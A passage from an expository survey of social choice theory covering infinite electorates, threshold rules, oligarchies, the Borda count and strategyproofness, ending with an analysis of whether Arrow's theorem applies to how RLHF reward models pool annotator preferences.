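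If the planner recognises such a coalition, the argument about A and B applies to it and its complement. Otherwise, one side of every recognised division has greater cardinality. These larger sides form an ultrafilter, so society can always follow the larger side. The rule that follows all but finitely many people treats everyone alike in this way. Mihara considers this exception trivial because the planner never faces two sides of the same size.

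Anonymity is too weak if it only lets finitely many people exchange rankings. Suppose the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a free ultrafilter makes the multiples of 1,000 decisive. A finite exchange moves only finitely many voters from one side to the other, so it cannot change the ultrafilter rule's result. The rule therefore satisfies this weak form of anonymity, even though one-thousandth of the voters can overrule all the others.

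Mihara claims that every non-dictatorial rule satisfying Arrow's original conditions also satisfies the weaker condition, but he overlooks tie-breakers. Suppose voter 1 decides whenever the ultrafilter rule yields a tie. If voter 1 prefers x to y, voter 2 prefers y to x and everyone else is indifferent, society ranks x above y. If voters 1 and 2 swap rankings, society ranks y above x.

Allowing every exchange has the opposite fault, because it forces ties between groups of very different sizes. In *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population*, Fey (2002) considers votes between two alternatives in the same numbered society. He assumes that the rule treats the alternatives alike and that gaining supporters never harms an alternative. If the rule must also permit every exchange, two alternatives tie whenever each has infinitely many supporters, because an exchange can then swap the two sides.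 For example, an alternative supported only by every millionth voter would tie with one supported by everyone else.

Fey prefers an intermediate condition that Luc Lauwers proposed. It allows voters to exchange rankings only if, among the first n voters, the share whose rankings move to someone beyond voter n approaches zero as n grows. For example, each odd-numbered voter can exchange rankings with the next voter, because at most one ranking then moves past any given n. But voters 3, 6, 9 and so on cannot exchange rankings, in order, with voters 1, 2, 4 and so on, because about a third of the first n rankings would move past voter n.

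Under this condition, the rule has to compare the share of the first n voters who support each alternative, in the limit as n grows, at least when those limits exist. Majority rule does this, and other such rules require a larger share. But the limits depend on how we number the voters. Renumbering could turn the multiples of 3 from a third of society into half or almost all of it. Fey's condition is therefore most natural where the order has meaning, as with successive generations.

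In an infinite society, unanimity and anonymity can each be defined in several ways. Cato (2017), in *Unanimity, anonymity, and infinite population*, finds that only some combinations of these definitions are possible.

### Majority rule and equal roles

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with finitely many voters and two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, treats the alternatives alike and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if x is winning or tied and one voter changes in favour of x, x wins. Under majority rule, a coalition is decisive if it contains more than half of the voters, and a coalition of exactly half can block.

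With three or more alternatives, majority voting on each pair still satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and anonymity, but the result may not be a ranking because Condorcet cycles can occur.

May's theorem requires full anonymity, which is stronger than giving every voter the same role. Suppose nine voters form three districts of three. Each district chooses between x and y by majority, and the alternative that wins more districts wins overall. Every voter has the same role, because any two voters could trade places if we relabelled people and districts. But voters 1 and 2 in the first district and voters 4 and 5 in the second can together impose x against the other five. Four supporters of x would lose if two were in one district and one in each of the others.

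We can repeat this grouping, so that three districts form a region, three regions form a province and so on. With ten levels there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 voters, and a suitably placed coalition of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about 1.7% of the electorate, can impose its choice. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues (2021) study rules that satisfy a weaker symmetry condition than May's but still treat voters equally. They show that winning coalitions under such rules can be a vanishing fraction of the population, but their size is always at least the square root of the number of voters, which is 243 for 59,049 voters.

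No choice of voting weights would turn the district rule into majority rule. The nine voters form 27 winning coalitions of four members, and each voter belongs to 12 of them. If each of these coalitions had more than half of the total weight, the 27 coalition weights would add up to more than 13.5 times the total. But they add up to exactly 12 times the total, because each voter's weight is counted 12 times.

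In *The Measurable Majority*, Moss and Pedersen (2026) start with a finite electorate and a list of the coalitions that someone regards as majorities. They ask whether some finitely additive measure gives exactly those coalitions a strict majority, and they identify a necessary and sufficient coherence criterion. The criterion has infinitely many instances, and *Measurable Majorities Are Not Finitely Axiomatizable* (2026) proves that no finite list of axioms in Moss and Pedersen's formal language could replace it. We therefore cannot recognise a true majority rule by checking a short list of properties, such as whether winning coalitions still win when they gain members.

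### Thresholds that prevent cycles

Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent cycles. Suppose there are m alternatives, and society ranks x above y only when more than (m − 1)/m of the people strictly prefer x to y. If neither alternative has this much support, the two are tied.

To see why no cycle can occur, suppose society ranked some alternatives in a cycle. With only m alternatives, the cycle has at most m steps. At each step, less than 1/m of the people fail to share society's preference, so the share of people who fail to do so at one or more steps is less than m × 1/m = 1. Someone must therefore share society's preference at every step. That person's preferences would be cyclic, which is impossible because individual rankings are transitive.

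The threshold cannot be any lower. Suppose five groups of equal size rank five alternatives as follows:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | b, c, d, e, a |
| 3 | c, d, e, a, b |
| 4 | d, e, a, b, c |
| 5 | e, a, b, c, d |

Four of the five groups prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and so on, ending with four that prefer e to a. If 80% were enough to rank one alternative above another, society's preferences would form a cycle. If the threshold is above 80%, all five alternatives are tied.

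As the number of alternatives grows, imposing a ranking becomes harder and blocking one becomes easier:

| Number of alternatives | Share needed to impose a ranking | Share enough to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | More than 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | More than 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 10 | More than 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 100 | More than 99/100 | 1/100 |

If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, only unanimity exceeds the threshold, so each voter can block any ranking.

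The proof requires only that any m decisive coalitions have a member in common. To exclude cycles however many alternatives there are, we need the same to hold for any finite number of decisive coalitions. Mathematicians call a family of coalitions with this property a prefilter if adding people to any coalition in the family always gives another coalition in the family. *Acyclicity, anonymity, and prefilters* (Bossert and Cato 2020) credits Donald Brown and Jeffrey Banks with establishing the link between prefilters and rules that exclude cycles. In a finite society, at least one person belongs to every coalition in a prefilter. If the rule is also anonymous, everyone belongs to every decisive coalition, so only the whole society is decisive.

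A threshold rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA and counts people equally, but the social preference it produces can fail to be transitive. With three alternatives, the threshold is two thirds. Suppose 60% of voters rank them x, y, z, 20% rank them y, z, x, and 20% rank them z, x, y. Then 80% prefer x to y and 80% prefer y to z, but only 60% prefer x to z, so x and z are tied. Because the social preference has no cycles, there is still at least one alternative with no other ranked above it.

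When a rule excludes cycles but need not be transitive, a larger coalition can have less power than a smaller one. Bossert and Suzumura give an example with seven voters and three alternatives. Society ranks x above y if five voters prefer x and two prefer y, but leaves the pair unranked if six prefer x and one prefers y. The rule still excludes cycles for the same reason as before. Each step of a cycle would have at most two opponents, so three steps would have at most six, and at least one of the seven voters would agree with all three.

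#### What happens when neither side reaches the threshold

In practice, a special-majority rule often keeps the status quo unless enough people want to change it, so a group that can block change can also decide the outcome. If a reform needs the support of more than 80%, any 20% who prefer the status quo can impose it on everyone else, while supporters of the reform need more than four times as many people.

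Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, argue that the common complaint about the conservative bias of special majorities applies only to asymmetrical rules. A symmetrical rule, which requires the same special majority for either alternative, removes the bias but often reaches no verdict.

### Oligarchies and filters

Threshold rules can violate transitivity even for society's strict preferences. If we require strict preferences to be transitive but allow intransitive ties, the decisive coalitions form a filter, as they do when society may leave pairs unranked.

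In a finite society, we can intersect all the decisive coalitions one at a time. The result is itself decisive, so it is the smallest decisive coalition. Each of its members has a veto. To prove this, suppose that in some profile society ranks x above y although one member, Ann, prefers y to x. We then move a third alternative, z, so that everyone ranks z above x and everyone except Ann also ranks z above y. Ann may rank z and y in either order.

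Society ranks z above x by weak Pareto and still ranks x above y by IIA, so it ranks z above y. This holds however Ann ranks z against y, so everyone except Ann is decisive for z over y, and hence for every pair. This contradicts the fact that Ann belongs to every decisive coalition. Society therefore cannot rank x above y when Ann prefers y.

The smallest decisive coalition is the oligarchy that Gibbard found for rules with intransitive ties. John Weymark proved in 1984 that an oligarchy also exists when society's ranking may be incomplete. In both cases, it can contain anywhere from one person to the whole society. Two people in a population of a million could form the oligarchy, and the rule could depend on their preferences alone. If the rule is anonymous, the oligarchy must include everyone, and society can rank x above y only if nobody prefers y.

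People outside the oligarchy may still have some influence. Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, classifies the possible rules for societies that may leave pairs unranked and gives an example with three voters:

- If voters 1 and 2 agree, they decide together.
- If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone.
- If voter 1 is indifferent, voters 2 and 3 must agree.
- In every other case, society leaves the pair unranked.

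Voters 1 and 2 form the oligarchy, but voter 3 can affect the outcome when voter 1 is indifferent. The decisive coalitions alone therefore do not determine the rule.

Eisermann also classifies the rules that must produce complete rankings. Suppose society must rank x above y whenever at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. The only rules satisfying this and IIA are hierarchies in which the first voter decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on. With four voters there are 4! = 24 such hierarchies, one for each order of the voters, and none of them depends on how many voters prefer x or y.

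#### Requiring almost everyone to agree

In an atomless society, transitive strict preferences are compatible with equal treatment by measure only if decisive coalitions contain almost everyone. Suppose a coalition of measure 0.99 were decisive. By equal treatment, any other coalition of measure 0.99 would prevail when everyone else opposed it, so it would be decisive too. But if we divide society into 100 equal groups, the 100 coalitions that each leave out one group have no member in common, so they cannot all be decisive. The same argument works for any measure below 1, with enough groups.

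Every group of positive measure can therefore block a ranking. If society ranked x above y although everyone in such a group preferred y, we could repeat the argument about Ann with the whole group in her place and conclude that the people outside the group are together decisive. That is impossible because their measure is less than 1.

The rule that requires all but a null set of people to agree, and otherwise declares a tie, satisfies these conditions. It gives no single person a veto, unlike an oligarchy in a finite society.

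### The Borda count

The Borda count gives up IIA instead. It always produces a complete and transitive ranking because it orders the alternatives by their total scores. It also satisfies weak Pareto and treats groups of equal size alike.

Suppose 100 voters rank three alternatives, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. At first, 51 voters rank them x, y, z and 49 rank them y, x, z. Then three of the 49 change their ranking to y, z, x.

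| | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 151 | 149 | 0 |
| After the change | 148 | 149 | 3 |

When the three voters move x below z, x loses three points and y overtakes it. No voter has changed how they rank x against y, and 51 of the 100 still prefer x to y.

The three voters are pivotal but not decisive. If 52 voters had ranked the alternatives x, y, z and 48 had ranked them y, x, z, the same change by three of the 48 would have left x ahead of y by 149 points to 148. In the original profile, two voters making this change would have produced only a tie.

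The same calculation works for an atomless society if we replace the number of voters with measure. In the original profile, x leads by 0.02 points. Any group of measure above 0.02 can reverse the result by switching from y, x, z to y, z, x, but no individual can.

A decisive coalition under the Borda count must be much larger than a majority. With m alternatives, a voter who prefers x to y may give x only one more point than y, while a voter who prefers y may give y as many as m − 1 more points than x. A coalition of share c that prefers x is therefore certain to prevail only if c > (m − 1)(1 − c), or equivalently c > (m − 1)/m. A threshold rule needs the same share to prevent cycles.

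Under the Borda count with 100 voters and three alternatives, 67 voters are decisive but 66 are not. If 66 voters rank the alternatives x, y, z and the other 34 rank them y, z, x, then y beats x by 134 points to 132. Just over a third of the voters can therefore prevail, but only if enough of the rest rank y second. If the 66 ranked the alternatives x, z, y instead, y would get only 68 points and x would win.

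More generally, any group with more than half of the voters can guarantee that x finishes above y by ranking x first and y last. A group's power over the order of x and y therefore depends on where its members rank the other alternatives.

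## Misreported preferences in large societies

Under the Borda count, voters may gain by misreporting their rankings, because moving x further down their ballots can help y overtake x. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, y, z, w, in that order, and voter 3 prefers y, x, z, w. If everyone is truthful, x beats y by 11 points to 10. If voter 3 instead reports y, z, w, x, then x drops to 9 points and y wins with 10, which voter 3 prefers.

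### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting his or her preferences. Their theorem concerns social choice functions, which assign a single winner, rather than a ranking, to each profile of preferences. A social choice function is individually strategyproof if no voter can get a winner he or she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. In this setting, a dictator is a voter whose favourite among the alternatives that can win always wins.

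The theorem applies when there are finitely many voters, voters may hold any ranking, and at least three alternatives can win. Every individually strategyproof function then has a dictator. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the alternative you like less can only help it. Electing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof under Black's restriction, in which the alternatives lie along a line. A voter to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming to be to the right of it, which moves the result further from that voter's favourite.

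The original proofs used Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof function, we can construct a social ranking by comparing alternatives two at a time. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. Suppose rearranging the other alternatives on one voter's ballot changes the winner from x to y. If this voter prefers y, he could gain by reporting the new ballot when the old one is true, and if he prefers x, he could gain by doing the reverse. Since the function is strategyproof, the winner cannot change. Repeating this for each voter shows that the order of the other alternatives never matters, which gives us independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

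Changing the ballots one at a time works only if there are finitely many voters. In an infinite society, every profile we reach this way differs from the original in only finitely many ballots.

### When one false report changes nothing

In an atomless society, any social choice function that ignores null sets is individually strategyproof, because a single false report never affects the winner. Plurality rule, which elects the alternative with the largest measure of first places, is therefore individually strategyproof and has no dictator. The same is true of the perverse rule that elects the alternative with the smallest measure of first places. Since lying never hurts an individual either, individual strategyproofness no longer gives anyone a positive reason to be truthful.

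Groups of positive measure can still gain. Suppose society uses plurality rule and has these preferences:

| Share of society | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | x, y, z |
| 35% | y, z, x |
| 25% | z, y, x |

If everyone is truthful, x wins with 40%. But if a group of z's supporters with measure above 0.05 reports y as its favourite, y wins, and everyone in the group prefers y to x. A negligible voter therefore has no incentive to lie alone, but a coordinated group can still gain by lying, and the group can be smaller when the winner's lead is smaller.

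A group that could change the outcome by misreporting its preferences may be hard to assemble. Any one member could stay truthful without affecting the outcome, so members have no selfish reason to misreport or to refuse. Successful manipulation therefore depends on something outside the model, such as a party whose supporters follow its voting instructions.

In a large finite electorate, a group can have many members and still be a tiny share of the voters. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) studied how many voters a manipulating coalition must recruit under points systems such as plurality and the Borda count. They assumed that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of other voters. With a million voters and three candidates, the gap between two candidates' first-place totals then has a standard deviation of about 816 votes, or less than 0.1% of the electorate. Assuming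 equally likely rankings makes elections unusually close. If one candidate leads by a fixed percentage, the number of recruits needed grows in proportion to the electorate.

### Ruling out manipulation by groups

A social choice function is coalitionally strategyproof if no coalition can misreport jointly and get a winner that all its members prefer. With finitely many voters, at least three possible winners and no ties in individual rankings, this condition is equivalent to individual strategyproofness, because the functions that satisfy either condition are exactly the dictatorships.

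In an infinite society the two conditions differ. Mihara (2000), in *Coalitionally strategyproof functions depend only on the most-preferred alternatives*, gives an example with voters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and alternatives a, b and c. An alternative qualifies if infinitely many voters rank it first and only finitely many rank it last. If exactly one alternative qualifies, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is the alphabetically earliest alternative that infinitely many voters rank first. No individual can affect the result, because changing one ballot never makes a finite group infinite or an infinite group finite.

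Suppose the even-numbered voters rank the alternatives a, b, c and the odd-numbered voters rank them b, a, c. Both a and b qualify, so a wins. If the odd-numbered voters all report b, c, a, then infinitely many voters rank a last, so only b qualifies and b wins. The odd-numbered voters get their first choice by lowering its rival on their ballots, as voter 3 did under the Borda count.

Mihara interprets the voters as finitely many people in infinitely many possible states of the world. One person then controls the reports of infinitely many "voters" and can misreport for all of them without consulting anyone. This is his answer to the possible objection that a theory need not worry about infinitely many people coordinating their lies.

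Another objection is that outsiders might deter a coalition by threatening to misreport in response. Prasanta Pattanaik studied such counter-threats in the 1970s. Mihara replies that in politics outsiders often cannot predict which coalition is secretly forming, or do not bother to, so he leaves the condition unchanged.

### The function of Pazner and Wesley

Pazner and Wesley (1977), in *Stability of social choices in infinitely large societies*, proved that every infinite society has a coalitionally strategyproof social choice function that accepts every profile and has no dictator. They used a free ultrafilter, as in the ultrafilter rule for rankings, so that an alternative wins if the people who rank it first form a coalition in the ultrafilter.

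If there are finitely many alternatives, sorting people by their favourite divides society into finitely many groups. Exactly one of these groups is in the ultrafilter, so there is always one winner. With infinitely many alternatives, there may be no winner. In the earlier example, where voter 1 ranks alternative 1 first, voter 2 ranks alternative 2 first and so on, no alternative is ranked first by more than one voter.

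No coalition can manipulate this function. Suppose x wins and every member of some coalition prefers y to x. None of them ranks x first, so none belongs to the group that made x win. Whatever they report, everyone in that group still ranks x first, so x still wins.

The proof requires a free ultrafilter on the whole society, which, as noted earlier, nobody can specify explicitly when every group is a recognised coalition.

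### Why there are no other such functions

Pazner and Wesley's function uses only each person's favourite. A planner might want to use more information than this. If the even-numbered voters rank a first and the odd-numbered voters rank b first, for example, it might seem relevant that many people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. Mihara proved that a coalitionally strategyproof function can never use such information. He made these assumptions:

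- Society is infinite, and the recognised coalitions form any coalition algebra.
- There are finitely many alternatives, at least three, and each of them wins in some profile.
- Nobody is indifferent between two alternatives.
- For any x and y, the people who prefer x to y form a recognised coalition.

A coalition is "winning" if its members can elect any alternative by all ranking it first, whatever everyone else reports. The proof reduces the infinite problem to a finite one by dividing society into finitely many recognised coalitions and considering only profiles in which everyone within a part has the same ranking. Each part then behaves like one voter. No part can gain by misreporting, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one part, C, always gets its favourite in these profiles.

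We still have to show that C gets its favourite in all other profiles:

- Suppose the members of C share a ranking with x first, while the outsiders disagree among themselves. If x did not win, the outsiders could exploit this in the profile where they all rank x last. There, truthful reports would elect x, and by imitating the disagreement they would get something they all prefer.
- Suppose the members of C all rank x first but differ about the other alternatives. If x did not win, they could all gain by reporting one identical ranking with x first.

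C is therefore winning. No other part can be winning, because two disjoint winning coalitions could demand different winners. The overlap of two winning coalitions A and B is also winning. If we divide society into the people in both, in A only, in B only and in neither, one of these four parts is winning. It must share members with both A and B, so it is their overlap. The winning coalitions therefore form an ultrafilter, and x wins exactly when the people who rank x first form a winning coalition.

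Ishikawa and Nakamura proved in 1979 that the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter when every group is a recognised coalition. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao (2017) gave an elementary proof of this in *On the ultrafilter representation of coalitionally strategy-proof social choice functions*, using a simpler description of ultrafilters.

Since only favourites matter, the planner needs to recognise only the people who rank each alternative first, rather than, for each pair of alternatives x and y, the people who prefer x to y. Mihara shows that we can extend any coalitionally strategyproof function to all profiles that meet this weaker requirement without losing coalitional strategyproofness.

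In an atomless society with a countably additive measure, the earlier results about small groups also apply to elections. If we divide society into 101 groups of equal measure, one of them can elect its favourite even if the other 100 oppose it. The earlier argument about two halves of society also applies, so with three or more possible winners, any function that treats groups of equal measure alike can be manipulated by some coalition.

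### Constructing a function explicitly

In *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies*, Pazner and Wesley (1975) sought a function that can be stated explicitly. According to Mihara, they weakened the requirement instead of restricting the profiles. For any countable collection of coalitions, their function is safe from manipulation by all of them at almost every profile. But it also elects the same alternative at almost every profile, so coalitions have little to manipulate.

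*Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function* (Mihara, 2001) restricts the profiles but keeps the full strategyproofness requirement. The voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are at least three but finitely many alternatives, and no voter is indifferent between any two of them. The recognised coalitions form a countable algebra that includes every finite coalition, and for each alternative, the voters who rank it first must form a recognised coalition. Mihara defends countability by arguing that a written language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, so a planner can describe only countably many coalitions.

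He builds the ultrafilter as in his oracle construction, accepting each coalition on a list if its overlap with those already accepted is infinite. One of his examples places a voter at every rational number from 0 to 1, as in models of politics where people occupy positions on a spectrum. The planner recognises intervals with rational endpoints and finite unions of them. The list might begin with these intervals, endpoints included:

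| Next coalition | Overlap with the coalitions accepted so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | Accept |
| 1/4 to 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 | Accept |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Accept |
| 0 to 1/3 | Only the voter at 1/3 | Reject |

This requires no oracle, because a union of intervals contains infinitely many voters exactly when one of the intervals has positive length. The resulting function is explicit, and no coalition can manipulate it. But it is hardly democratic, because however finely we divide the spectrum, the voters in one short interval choose the winner.

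Mihara reaches a similar conclusion when each voter is a person in a particular state of the world. Suppose there are five people, who can each distinguish only four kinds of state and have one ranking for each kind. The 20 combinations of person and kind of state divide up the whole society, so one of them is a winning coalition, and that person's favourite in that kind of state is always chosen. This can be avoided only if at least one person can distinguish infinitely many states.

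### Weaker requirements

A rule that picks the winner by lottery can avoid a fixed dictator. Suppose the rule draws one voter at random, in proportion to measure, and elects that voter's favourite. A group with 30% of society then has a 30% chance of choosing the winner, and nobody gains by lying alone. As Mihara notes, Hylland proved in 1980 that such random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that satisfy a further condition.

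Groups can still gain from misreporting under random dictatorship. Suppose half of society ranks the alternatives x, z, y, the other half ranks them y, z, x, and everyone likes z almost as much as their favourite. If everyone reports truthfully, x and y each win with probability one half. If everyone reports z as their favourite, z is certain to win, and everyone prefers this to an even chance of their best or worst alternative. This misreporting harms nobody, so a violation of coalitional strategyproofness need not be a defect.

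Peleg and Peters, in *Consistent voting systems with a continuum of voters*, keep the winner certain but do not require truthful reporting. They found that the Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems still hold with a continuum of voters, with coalitions of positive size taking the place of single voters. They therefore require only that, for every profile of true preferences, some strong Nash equilibrium elects the alternative that truthful reports would have elected. A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no coalition can gain by departing while everyone else keeps to theirs.

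Plurality rule fails even this test. In the example where x has 40% of first places, truthful reports elect x, but 60% of society prefers y to x. Those 60% could make y win by all voting for y, whatever reports had elected x. Other functions pass the test, and Peleg and Peters characterise a class of anonymous ones.

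## Whether Arrow's theorem applies to pooled annotator preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model by combining many annotators' preferences between its outputs. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to this process and concluded that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions would let a single annotator decide. But the usual method of combining comparisons orders outputs as the Borda count does, so it violates one of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

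### From comparisons to scores

An annotator typically sees a prompt, such as a user's question, with two possible outputs, and chooses the better one. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that if several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers may first combine their answers, for example by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, which gives any output a single score, and train the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

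Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If outputs a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

This is a logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

To fit the model, the developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

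log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))).

Each term is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and large when it is far below.

### Why the scores give the Borda order

Suppose the developers can set each output's score freely, have unlimited data, and have every pair compared equally often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores then rank outputs by their average win rate against the other outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

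Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the best fit, no small change in a's score reduces the total, which gives the condition

sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the outputs c other than a. In other words, the scores predict as many wins for each output as it really had. We can include a itself in both sums by counting it as half a win, since σ(0) is also 1/2. The left side is then f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all the outputs. This function is the same for every output and increases with t, so one output scores higher than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

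Ranking outputs by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count. Under the Borda count, each annotator gives an output one point for every output they rank below it. With m outputs, an output's average win rate is its average number of points divided by m − 1. Annotators can therefore sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under the Borda count.

If one output wins every comparison, there may be no best fit, because raising that output's score always reduces the total loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large scores, and the fitted scores still rank the outputs in Borda order.

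In an example from their paper, 60% of annotators rank three outputs a, b, c, another 30% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 10% rank them c, b, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others. But a's average win rate is 60%, b's is 65% and c's is 25%, so b gets the highest score. If we set c's score to 0, the best fit gives a about 1.03 and b about 1.17:

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first output | Share the scores predict |
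|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 46% |
| a against c | 60% | 74% |
| b against c | 90% | 76% |

Training can magnify a small difference in scores. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 10, training multiplies the ratio of b's probability to a's by about 4.3, even though 60% of annotators prefer a.

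### Counting people or counting comparisons

The annotator pool consists of the people whose comparisons go into one training set. We can measure a group's size by its share of the people or of the comparisons. Standard fitting weights groups by their share of the comparisons, because the loss has one term for each comparison.

Suppose 10 of 100 annotators supply 60% of the comparisons between a and b. If these 10 prefer a and the other 90 prefer b, then a wins 60% of the comparisons. With only two outputs, a's fitted score is higher than b's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. We can count annotators equally by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied for that pair. Then b gets 90% of the total weight and leads by log 9, or about 2.2.

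Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the annotator for each comparison is drawn uniformly from the pool. With enough data, an annotator's share of the comparisons then matches their share of the pool. In practice the two measures can differ sharply. In a pool of 100, someone who supplied no comparisons has measure zero by the first and 1/100 by the second.

A group's share of the comparisons can also vary from pair to pair. Dai and Fleisig note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that nothing guarantees which annotators judge which outputs. A group might supply half of the comparisons between a and b and none of those between b and c, so no single number would describe its weight.

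### Arrow's premises one by one

#### Complete rankings

Mishra assumes that every annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of the outputs. But Dai and Fleisig point out that each annotator sees only a small part of an endless range of possible outputs, and that only a few annotators see any particular output.

We could suppose that each annotator has a complete ranking in mind and treat the comparisons as samples from it. If the developers sample all annotators and pairs equally, the fitted scores depend only on the profile of rankings, and the fitting procedure is a social welfare function in Arrow's sense. If they sample some pairs more often than others, the same profile can produce different scores. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this dependence on sampling for three types of annotator whose combined preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

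Win rates also contain less information than a profile. If half of the annotators rank the outputs a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them a, c, b and half rank them b, c, a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types. Arrow's theorem can still apply, because a social welfare function may ignore part of the profile.

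Random variation in people's answers departs further from Arrow's model. Someone who slightly prefers a to b might choose a 55% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers it might choose it 95% of the time. Win rates then reflect strength of preference, which Arrow deliberately left out, so two pools of annotators with identical rankings can produce different collective orders.

#### Unrestricted domain

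With the penalty for large scores, the fitting procedure accepts any set of comparisons, including contradictory ones, but some developers edit the comparisons first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that searches for cycles. When the comparisons in a cycle contradict a trusted reference model, the method corrects them or gives them less weight.

According to the paper, such cycles can arise from near ties, subjective tasks or conflicts between groups of annotators. Editing them may therefore remove real disagreement as well as mistakes. Editing also gives influence to whoever built the reference model, whereas under Black's restriction the annotators' own preferences rule out cycles.

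#### Weak Pareto

If every annotator prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to a third output also prefers a to that output. So a does at least as well as b against every other output, and it wins every comparison with b. Therefore a has a higher average win rate and a higher score than b, which means weak Pareto holds.

This argument can fail if the developers do not collect comparisons evenly. Suppose three groups of equal size rank four outputs as follows:

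| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | d, c, a, b |

Everyone prefers a to b. But suppose the developers collect only comparisons of a with c, c with d, and d with b. Then c beats a, d beats c, and b beats d, each in two thirds of their comparisons. Each result requires a score difference of log 2, so b ends up about 2.1 points above a. If all pairs were compared equally often, a would have an average win rate of 67% and b 33%.

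The argument can also fail if the developers cannot set each score freely. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the outputs, so changing one score usually changes others. For example, suppose the score must be a multiple of length, and outputs a, b and c have 1, 2 and 11 sentences. Everyone prefers c to a and a to b. Both comparisons with c favour the longer output, and the differences in length are much larger than between a and b. The best fit therefore gives longer outputs higher scores and puts b above a.

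According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of fitting objectives can reverse a unanimous preference when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer models. These results show that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in large reward models.

#### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

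In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, b scores higher than a. Suppose the 30% who rank the outputs b, c, a now rank them b, a, c. Then a wins 90% of its comparisons with c, and its average win rate rises from 60% to 75%, above b's 65%. This violates IIA, because a overtakes b even though nobody has changed how they rank a against b.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting doesn't solve the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this, and the scores then order outputs by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In Condorcet's profile, x, y and z each win one contest, so they tie. If the voter who ranks them y, z, x switches to y, x, z, then x wins two contests and y wins one. x now ranks above y, although no voter has changed how they rank those two.

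The scores can also depend on which outputs the developers include. Suppose 70% of annotators rank the outputs a, b, c and 30% rank them b, c, a. Then a has an average win rate of 70% and b has 65%. If we add a near-copy of c that everyone ranks next to c, a stays at 70% but b rises to about 77%. The set of alternatives has changed, as it did when Arrow struck a candidate off the ballot, so this doesn't violate IIA. Language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so the problem may be common. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outputs that resemble others, but someone has to decide how to measure resemblance.

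Because IIA fails, Arrow's theorem does not imply that a dictator exists. A dictator under the Borda count with m outputs would need more than (m − 1)/m of the total weight, the share that makes a coalition decisive. In a pool of 100 people with equal weight, each person has only 1%. But if each comparison has equal weight instead, someone who supplied 70% of the comparisons for every pair among three outputs would be a dictator. They would lose this power if the developers weighted people equally.

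#### A transitive output

Scores are numbers, so the order they give is always complete and transitive. Any cycle in the annotators' combined preferences therefore disappears when the developers fit the scores.

### What a single score cannot represent

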